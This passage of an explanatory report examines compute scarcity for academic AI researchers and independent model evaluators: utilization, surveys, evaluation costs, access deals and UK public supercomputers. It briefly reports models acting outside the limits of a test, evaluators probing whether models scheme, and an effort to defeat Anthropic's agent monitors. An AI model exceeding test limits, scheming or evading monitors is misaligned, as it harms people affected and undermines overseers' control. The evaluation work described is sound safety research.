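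The best example in Cast AI's report, a cluster of 136 H200s, reached 49% utilization. Some idle time is unavoidable for GPUs that answer users' requests, because they have to stay ready between requests. But a company at 5% could do the same work with about a tenth of its GPUs if it could match that cluster.

The figure is much weaker evidence about the biggest AI developers. SemiAnalysis reports that they usually rent bare machines and run them with their own engineers, so Cast AI's customers are unlikely to be representative of them. Cast AI's data can't support the TechRadar article's accusation that OpenAI and similar companies are hoarding chips they barely use.

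Chips can sit idle during a real shortage, because a researcher can't use a GPU that a company has rented and won't release. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's co-founder, says companies keep spare GPUs because replacements take a long time to arrive and they fear they won't get the capacity back. This hoarding leaves fewer chips for everyone else and pushes up the price, which gives companies another reason to hoard.

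Some spare capacity returns to the market. The Wall Street Journal found startups reselling compute they had bought for demand that never came, and SemiAnalysis heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. A few leftover GPUs for a few weeks could suit a small research group, since many safety experiments fit on a single GPU. But the group can't plan a project around another company's surplus, and the Journal warns that startups desperate for compute have turned to providers, some of which lack proper security.

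## What academic researchers have, and whether compute is what limits them

Few academic AI researchers rent chips. Most share machines that their universities own, so the rental prices of 2026 affect them only indirectly. Surveys find that many have too little compute for some of their work, but the largest survey suggests that a lack of people or data holds them back more often.

### A few GPUs for a few days

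*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time on one experiment. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest generation of data-centre GPUs.

About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A server with eight Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. A university that can keep such a server busy therefore saves money by buying it.

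GPU counts don't fully measure how hard it is to use the GPUs. Respondents complained of waiting up to two or three days, and longer before deadlines. At 41% of respondents' institutions, the cluster couldn't spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of the models researchers can train. Resources also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four GPUs, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

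The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. People frustrated by a lack of GPUs were probably more likely to answer.

An earlier, larger survey had similar results. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) is based on 312 replies from people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The survey ran from 12 to 29 July 2021, and about a quarter of the respondents worked in industry.

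Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight. The least-equipped 87.8%, about 200 people, averaged about five GPUs each and together had only 9.7% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs that respondents reported. The 15 people with more than 100 GPUs each had 85.6% of the total.

The 9.7% figure depends heavily on a few answers. Without the largest answer, 3,000 GPUs, the share of the bottom 87.8% would rise to about 13%. A few very large answers hardly affect the 62% figure. Of the respondents, 57.4% said that a lack of compute had stopped them from running an important experiment in the previous year.

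### What those GPUs can train

Academics commonly assume that they can't pre-train a model (train it from scratch). Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on several well-known open models. They timed a few training steps on each set of GPUs and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the full run. They also tried nearly 3,000 combinations of hardware and software settings to find the fastest.

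Pythia-1B's developers trained the 1-billion-parameter language model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings. The table shows the estimated number of days to train each Pythia model once with the best settings. In 2024, an RTX 3090 cost about $1,300, an A6000 $4,800 and an A100 $19,000.

| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s | Four A6000s | Four A100s | Four H100s | Eight H100s |
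|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 | 32 |

A well-equipped group with four A100s could therefore train the 1-billion-parameter model in under three weeks. The 6.9-billion-parameter model would take nearly six months on the same chips, or almost five years on four RTX 3090s.

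But a controlled experiment needs more than one run. A group with four A100s would need 108 days to compare two training methods on the 1-billion-parameter model, with three runs of each. The same six runs would take 18 days on a 160-million-parameter model, but the results might not hold for larger models.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model someone else has trained, takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which it took about seven minutes on a single desktop GPU. Many academic groups also have enough compute for much safety research. For example, each of Anthropic's automated alignment projects used 75 H200-hours of training. Four A100s could do that in about two days, going by the table and assuming an H200 matches an H100, since the two do arithmetic at about the same speed. Paying for the AI agents used in these projects could be harder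 for a group whose only compute is the university cluster.

### How far ahead industry is

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the hardware behind 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than any academic team.

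A study of 650 notable AI models classed a model as large if it was in the top quarter for compute when released. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one. Most of the other six presumably came from collaborations or other kinds of organisation.

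Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs people could use. They did find a gap between professors and researchers at large companies, but its p-value of 0.083 was well above the strict 0.005 threshold they set because they were comparing many pairs of groups. Both results make sense if a few industry teams have enormous resources and most have roughly what a university group has. Lee and colleagues interpret their data this way, and Besiroglu and colleagues also note that some industry teams have no more resources than academics.

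The gap in computing power between universities and industry is probably widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the large computer clusters of more than 50 American universities. It reports that university capacity grew about 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, over five years university capacity would multiply by 2.3 and industry capacity by nearly 18, so the ratio of industry to university capacity would grow almost eightfold.

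These growth rates are weak evidence, because Shu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them. They also rate some industrial machines by operations on 8-bit numbers but the national laboratories' machines by operations on 64-bit numbers, which take chips much longer. They write that speed at the national laboratories doubled every 18 months, but that would be growth of 59% a year, not 43%. Their two example machines imply about 72%.

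The direction is much less doubtful than the size. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that industry's compute grew considerably faster than 78% that year. Shu and colleagues expect a $45 million cluster of 760 Nvidia GPUs at Texas A&M University to be among the most powerful AI machines on any North American campus, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

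### People and data ahead of compute

More compute may not be what academics need most. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to weigh compute against people and data, and the researchers usually gave compute less weight.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conducted the survey before ChatGPT existed, with pilots in late spring 2022, the main survey in June and a small follow-up in July. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) published the first results in April 2023.

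The researchers drew up a list of people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and added industry staff they found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Two-thirds of those who replied in full worked in academia and 29% in industry. The list had about 31,000 addresses, so if everyone on it received an invitation, fewer than 2% replied.

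In the survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This doesn't show that talent was scarce, since nearly every project needs skilled people. Respondents' spending priorities are better evidence of scarcity. If their project's budget doubled, about half (52%) would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, around a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

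Respondents also said that they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Academics and industry staff reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, so this is compatible with the hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues measured.

People who already used a lot of compute were an exception, as they worried more about having enough in future. Academics who used the most worried more than any other group. According to CSET, heavy users also chose compute more often as their first spending priority. Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users may be the most eager to claim any new supply, so a programme open to everyone could widen the gap between them and other researchers.

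### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. Lee and colleagues asked whether people lacked compute, but not whether they lacked something else more. In both surveys, a majority had run into the limits of their compute. In the Gelles survey, 57% had rejected a project for lack of compute at least once in the past two years. Lee and colleagues found that 57.4% had been unable to run an important experiment. The near-match is a coincidence, since the questions differ. In the CSET survey, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute.

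The 2023 chip shortage explains little of the conflict between the surveys. CSET ran its survey before the shortage, and Lee and colleagues, who ran theirs almost a year before CSET, already found most respondents short of compute. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics after the shortage had begun and describe their results as similar to Lee's.

Gelles and Kinoshita offered another explanation in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that need little, so they don't feel the lack of it. One respondent had deliberately chosen projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block and saw "several lifetimes worth of projects" of that kind.

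An example with invented numbers shows how this could distort survey results. Two researchers each want to run a project that needs 5,000 GPU-hours, but settle for a less valuable one that needs 500. The first has 1,000 hours and the second has 2,500. Suppose a bigger budget could at most double their hours. The first would still have too few for the better project, so they say they would rather hire a student. The second would have enough, so they ask for compute. The survey then records a light user who is content with their compute and a heavy user who is worried about it, although both are giving up the better project because they lack compute.

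This fits the CSET results, but so does the simpler explanation that light users work on questions that don't need more compute. A funder could find out which is right by giving randomly chosen researchers much more compute, perhaps more than double their current hours, and seeing whether they change what they study.

Differences between subfields probably matter too. All of Lee's respondents worked in language processing, where models had been growing fast, while CSET's respondents also included many people in computer vision, robotics and other fields. Gelles and colleagues identify language modellers as a group with unusual needs, but had too few in their sample to draw strong conclusions.

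### What happens to the research

Pre-training experiments are among the first that academics give up. In the Khandelwal survey, only 17% of respondents used their GPUs to pre-train models with fewer than a billion parameters. Between 70% and 80% used them for work that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Most respondents said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware.

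Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the whole field learns more slowly as a result. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, but later controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Researchers might have found this out sooner if more groups had been able to run such experiments. But this is one case, and nobody can count the experiments that researchers never tried. Safety researchers face the same limit on experiments if they want to know whether different training data would have prevented a harmful behaviour in a large model.

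Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a shift in research topics across about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 25 subfields. A 10% rise in these terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, or 2.76% in language modelling. This doesn't show that compute caused the fall, because companies may bring both more researchers and bigger machines to a topic when it becomes commercially valuable.

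Academics have also come to rely on models that companies release. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT (a language model Google released in 2018) or its close relatives more than tripled, to 65. Released models let academics study systems they could not afford to train. But companies decide which models to release, which influences what academics study.

Even an open model may be too big for the GPUs a researcher has. Four A100s with 320 gigabytes of memory between them can hold at most 160 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each, and that leaves no room for the calculations. Several leading open models are larger. Researchers can compress a model to make it fit, but the compressed version may behave differently.

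Academics who pay to use a closed model face two problems that more GPUs wouldn't solve. They can see the model's answers but not its weights or activations, which makes much interpretability work impossible. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and other researchers then can't repeat the experiment.

There is little evidence that a lack of compute drives academics into industry. Most academics surveyed by CSET did not name compute as a major reason they might leave, though heavy users were more likely to consider it important. The survey's academic respondents could not include people who had already left for companies with more chips, so the results may understate the effect. Companies also offer higher salaries and private data, which makes it hard to isolate the role of compute.

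Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that large models will receive less outside scrutiny as academics fall behind. They infer this from who builds the models and don't measure scrutiny itself. The history of BERT suggests that academics will examine an industry model closely if they can obtain and run it. Their argument is stronger for closed models and for open models too large to run on a university's machines.

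### The picture in late 2026

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) gives newer figures on research spending, but not on GPUs. Median research spending at American computing departments that award PhDs rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation. In the latest year, most of the growth went to the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed.

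Federal grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new awards with roughly the same total funding, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Many academics therefore had a smaller chance of winning a grant when prices rose and deliveries were delayed in 2026.

Shared national machines help some researchers without equipment of their own, but most users are at well-equipped universities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. NSF described access to AI infrastructure as "highly uneven" when it announced a programme of regional computing hubs in 2026.

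The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) covers the computing, data and networks that NSF provides for all the sciences. It concludes that the number of researchers who depend on these systems and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment. The National Academies presented the report on 12 November 2026, a day before Allen and Taufer's article appeared.

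Allen and Taufer still cite a 2024 survey, with the same results as Khandelwal's, for how much compute an individual academic can use. They report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI's data for that year showed none from academia. Their other main figures are older, except for the growth rates.

| Finding | When the data are from |
|---|---|
| 62% of language-processing researchers had fewer than eight GPUs | July 2021 |
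| Industry teams used hardware five times as powerful | Papers from 2021 |
| Researchers put people ahead of compute | Spring and summer 2022 |
| The typical academic had four GPUs for days, and 85% had no cloud budget | April 2024 |
| University clusters grew 18% a year and industry's 78% | 2020 to 2025 |

CSET's ranking of people ahead of compute is probably the finding most in need of a new survey. Some respondents who would have used a larger budget to hire staff in 2022 might now spend part of it on AI agents instead, and so ask for compute.

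## What independent evaluators pay for, and who supplies it

Independent evaluators often have to test closed models, so the compute they need is mostly inference on someone else's chips. Developers charge for this by the token, which is a word or part of a word. An academic with four GPUs, by contrast, can study a small open model for as long as the project lasts.

### The bill for a test

To evaluate a model, researchers give it a set of tasks, let it try each one once or several times, and score the results. The cost is roughly

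cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token + machines

The machines are the ordinary computers a model uses during a test, for example to write and run software. Their cost adds up in a long test because each run occupies its own isolated machine until it ends. Some evaluators also pay for a second model to score or summarise the results.

Many early evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Such tests are cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a question and answer totaling 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents, so asking 100 questions ten times each costs $20.

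An agent costs far more, because at each step the model generally reads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 200,000 at step 100. For k steps of m tokens each, the total is

m(1 + 2 + … + k) = mk(k + 1)/2

A run of 100 steps therefore takes 10.1 million tokens and costs $101. Running 100 such tasks ten times each costs $101,000. If the tasks take twice as many steps, the cost roughly quadruples.

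Developers reduce this cost by caching: they store text the model has already processed and charge less when it reads the text again. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. With that discount, the run in the example costs about $12 and the whole test about $11,900, which is still almost 600 times the cost of the questions.

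### Why a few runs tell you little

A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because it picks its words partly at random. Evaluators therefore estimate a success rate, p, from n runs. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Since n is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many runs, and so about four times as much money.

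If a model completes a hacking task in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 7% to 65%. The evaluator can't tell whether the model would succeed rarely or most of the time. The table shows what happens if the evaluator buys more runs at $300 each and the model keeps succeeding in 30% of them.

| Successes | Runs | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost |
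|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 14.5 points | 7% to 65% | $3,000 |
| 12 | 40 | 7.2 points | 17% to 47% | $12,000 |
| 48 | 160 | 3.6 points | 23% to 38% | $48,000 |

Rare behaviour is even more expensive to test for. If a model never misbehaves in 10 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 26%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 runs with no misbehaviour, which would cost $90,000 for one task.

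An evaluator who can afford 100 runs also has to choose between testing more tasks and repeating each task more often. Running 100 different tasks once each usually gives a better estimate of overall ability, because repeating one task doesn't show how the model would do on the others. An evaluator who instead runs ten tasks ten times each learns how reliably the model does those ten, which may matter more if the tasks are dangerous.

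Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test systems of several agents rather than single models. Evaluators then need more runs to get a clear answer, and each run is more expensive.

### What tests have cost

AI is getting cheaper quickly, but evaluators of the newest models don't benefit much. Gundlach and colleagues combined token counts from Epoch AI's test runs with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of testing the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Testing costs rose because newer models were larger and generated longer reasoning before answering.

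If costs triple, an evaluator on a fixed budget can afford a third as many runs, and the standard error grows by about 70%. If costs rise 18-fold, the error more than quadruples. These growth rates are rough because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. Across all the models in their data, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software, stayed about level, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

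They also note that one academic team spent $5,000 to test how well GPT-4 handled long texts, and that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of evaluation costs. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave every model the same budget so that the scores would be comparable. A full run costs about $20,000 per model, so testing the first five models cost up to $100,000. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two.

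Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. The model solved three more problems, and the total cost of all attempts passed $220,000. Its four solutions to those problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the $300 limit. The budget therefore affected how capable the model looked. Astra scored 3% under the benchmark's rules but solved 7% of the problems at least once when Epoch AI spent more.

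One attempt can also miss what a model can do. Astra solved two of the extra problems in only one of three attempts. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt fails two times out of three, and three attempts all fail 30% of the time. But more spending may only add confidence that the model can't do a task. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems without solving any.

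Evaluators can't just wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Once those solutions enter the training data of new models, a correct answer no longer shows that a model can solve the problem itself.

The $220,000 is more than twice the $100,000 grant in the earlier examples, but only about 0.002% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer can therefore easily give away tests that many outside groups could never afford, even during a chip shortage.

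### Who supplies the access

Evaluators can get access to models in five main ways, and often combine them.

| Route | Who pays for the compute | Who can end it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits or access | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer declines to share |
| Paid public access | The evaluator | The developer or a cloud company | Unreleased models and internal versions |
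| Open models on the evaluator's chips | The evaluator | Nobody, or the landlord if the chips are rented | Closed models |
| Government cluster | The public | The government | Closed models, unless the developer cooperates |
| Embedded evaluation | Usually the developer | The developer | Anything outside the agreed scope |

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, depends heavily on free access to AI companies' models. By its own account, it accepts no money from these companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was also willing to take donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It has since stopped accepting donations from employees of frontier companies, but it still takes the tokens. Donations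 could pay for some of those tokens, but not for access to unreleased models.

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that companies had given it compute credits but had made no formal commitments on access. Under such an arrangement, a company can withdraw its help without breaking a promise. It may never need to, because evaluators who hope to be invited to test its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

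*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's approach to outside testers. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays them with money or subsidised compute and never ties payment to the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time. Developers have some reason to keep inviting outsiders. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, partly because the company worked with a range of external testers.

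For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before publication.

Evaluators can also come to depend on a developer before any testing begins, when the developer pays for the benchmark. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, according to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI has admitted that it should have told them more and promised to improve its disclosures.

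An evaluator can limit the harm, and check for it, by keeping some test problems hidden from the developer. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 hidden problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so there is no sign that the company's access raised the score, though the numbers are small.

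### Short windows and rate limits

Paying customers don't need permission to publish, but they usually have to wait until the model is on sale and use the version and settings the developer offers. Epoch AI first tested GPT-5 Pro in the ChatGPT web app because the model had no API, the interface that lets software send it tasks. Epoch reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that it repeated the test when an API became available. Each run solved six problems, and the two runs solved eight different problems between them. Two runs are too few to tell whether the difference came from the setup or from chance.

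Developers usually also limit how much a customer can use a model at once, and the customer may not be able to raise that limit quickly by paying more. Suppose an evaluator wants to run a model on all 68 Erdős problems for the full 72 hours each and can run ten at a time. The test takes seven rounds of three days each, or 21 days. If the model comes out in a week, the evaluator can finish only two rounds, or 20 full-length attempts.

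The evaluator then has to leave out tasks, which makes the result less certain, or shorten the runs. Shorter runs bias the result downward because the model fails tasks it would have finished with more time. In the benchmark run, Astra took 15 and 16 hours to solve its two problems, so a 12-hour limit would have given it a score of zero. Averaging over more short runs would not correct this bias.

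Until recently, many outside evaluators received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose earlier in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Early access gives testers more time, but an early version may behave differently from the one the public gets.

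### Open models and government testers

Evaluators who run open models on chips they own or rent avoid these limits. They can start whenever they like, look inside the model and repeat the test years later on the same version. Those who rent face the same prices and minimum orders as other small buyers.

The main drawback of open models is that they are usually not the most capable. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open models gave the best value at low and middling prices on a test of difficult science questions, but closed models had most of the lowest error rates. Dangerous new abilities will probably appear first in closed models, which evaluators can't download.

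Governments can pay for chips on their own, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and with the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. A public cluster would let these institutes run open models and test environments without asking any company, but it wouldn't give them the weights of a closed model.

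### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Compute seems to be one of the less disputed parts of these agreements. OpenAI promised Apollo Research and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", according to terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The promise doesn't specify how much compute, so OpenAI and the evaluators may disagree about how much the evaluators need.

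Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, lists the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can work with a handful of OpenAI's models and review some of the company's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

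The other assessments are also limited. A six-person team from Apollo Research will stay for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will start by studying a single large training run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

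Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

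Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. These evaluators would be less financially dependent on Anthropic, but if they also had to pay for inference, a few tests as large as Epoch AI's could use up much of a small group's budget. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the problem, "as always, is money".

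### Too little compute or too little access?

Little public evidence shows that scarce compute has prevented evaluators from running tests, and most of it concerns price. One group of evaluators wrote on social media that it had not yet tested o3 because a run would cost more than $10,000. Gundlach and colleagues argue that testing is too expensive for many independent and academic evaluators, but they measured prices and did not count cancelled tests. Neither case shows that an evaluator with enough money was unable to run a test because no chips were available.

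Hiring may limit evaluators more than compute does. Barnes has said that METR's fundraising partly limits its hiring, because AI companies pay so much. Some useful tests need little compute but unusual access. In 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was short of people and time. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. With more chips they could have run more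 agents, but they would still have needed people to check the results.

Many of the known restrictions concern secrecy. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or "technical infeasibility". In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

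Developers also have good security reasons to restrict access. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models acted outside the limits of a test. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to test its hacking ability, so a mistake in the setup can put other people's systems at risk. A larger compute budget wouldn't give a developer more reason to trust an evaluator with such a model.

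If a developer says it isn't feasible to run an old version of a model for an evaluator, outsiders may still struggle to tell whether it is short of chips or doesn't want anyone to test that version. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If it also publishes OpenAI's reasons, other researchers could begin to count the tests that evaluators can't run because compute is scarce.

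## Ways of reserving compute for research, and their limits

Academic researchers, evaluators and safety teams tend to lose out to bigger or more profitable users when they compete for chips. Reserved compute is capacity set aside for a named purpose and closed to other users, so these groups don't have to compete with them for it. Governments reserve compute by buying machines for researchers, and donors do it by giving away computing time. An AI company can also reserve some of its own chips for its safety team. The protection lasts only as long as nobody cancels the reservation and someone replaces aging chips.

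### From application to queue

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of public supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. Its simplest entry route, Gateway, gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours but no money, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that funds British research.

Staff from UKRI and the government department behind the programme briefly review each application. They ask what is new about the project's use of AI, what it will produce and how it supports the government's priorities. They sort the applications into three tiers and hand out hours every two weeks, starting with the top tier. When there are too few hours, they choose partly by lottery and favour people who haven't used the machines before. Any hours left can go to the middle tier. Successful applicants should get access about a month after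 applying, and unsuccessful applicants have to apply again.

An award of GPU-hours doesn't give the researcher particular chips. The researcher sends jobs to a scheduler, a program that starts each one when enough GPUs are free. A job that needs many GPUs at once usually waits longer than a small one. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, runs at more than 90% of capacity, and its operators keep the rest free to prevent long queues, according to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*

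The table shows AIRR's three main routes as *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* described them in June 2026. The last column gives the number of GPUs that would use up the award if they ran continuously.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in UK universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 |
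| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams from universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |

A Gateway award therefore provides about as many GPUs as the typical academic in the 2024 survey already had, though most of those academics had slower chips. The same compute would have cost $23,500 at the March 2026 contract price, and would cover the training for more than 130 projects like those of Anthropic's automated researchers. The three-month limit is much better suited to researchers whose code is ready to run than to those who need to think for weeks between experiments. UKRI allows one 50% top-up for projects that have used over 90% of their hours and still have time left.

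All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, which rules out a foreign evaluator working alone. A British safety nonprofit appears to qualify for Gateway, whose list of suitable topics includes resistance to adversarial attacks. The nonprofit would still have to argue that its project serves the government's priorities, which are mostly about growth, health and public services.

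### How large Britain's public machines are

In July 2024, a year into the first chip shortage, neither of AIRR's original machines was fully running. Dawn, at Cambridge, had about 400 Intel chips open to early users, and Isambard-AI was still under construction, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The full service opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips at Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips at Cambridge, and it had the same number of chips in April 2026.

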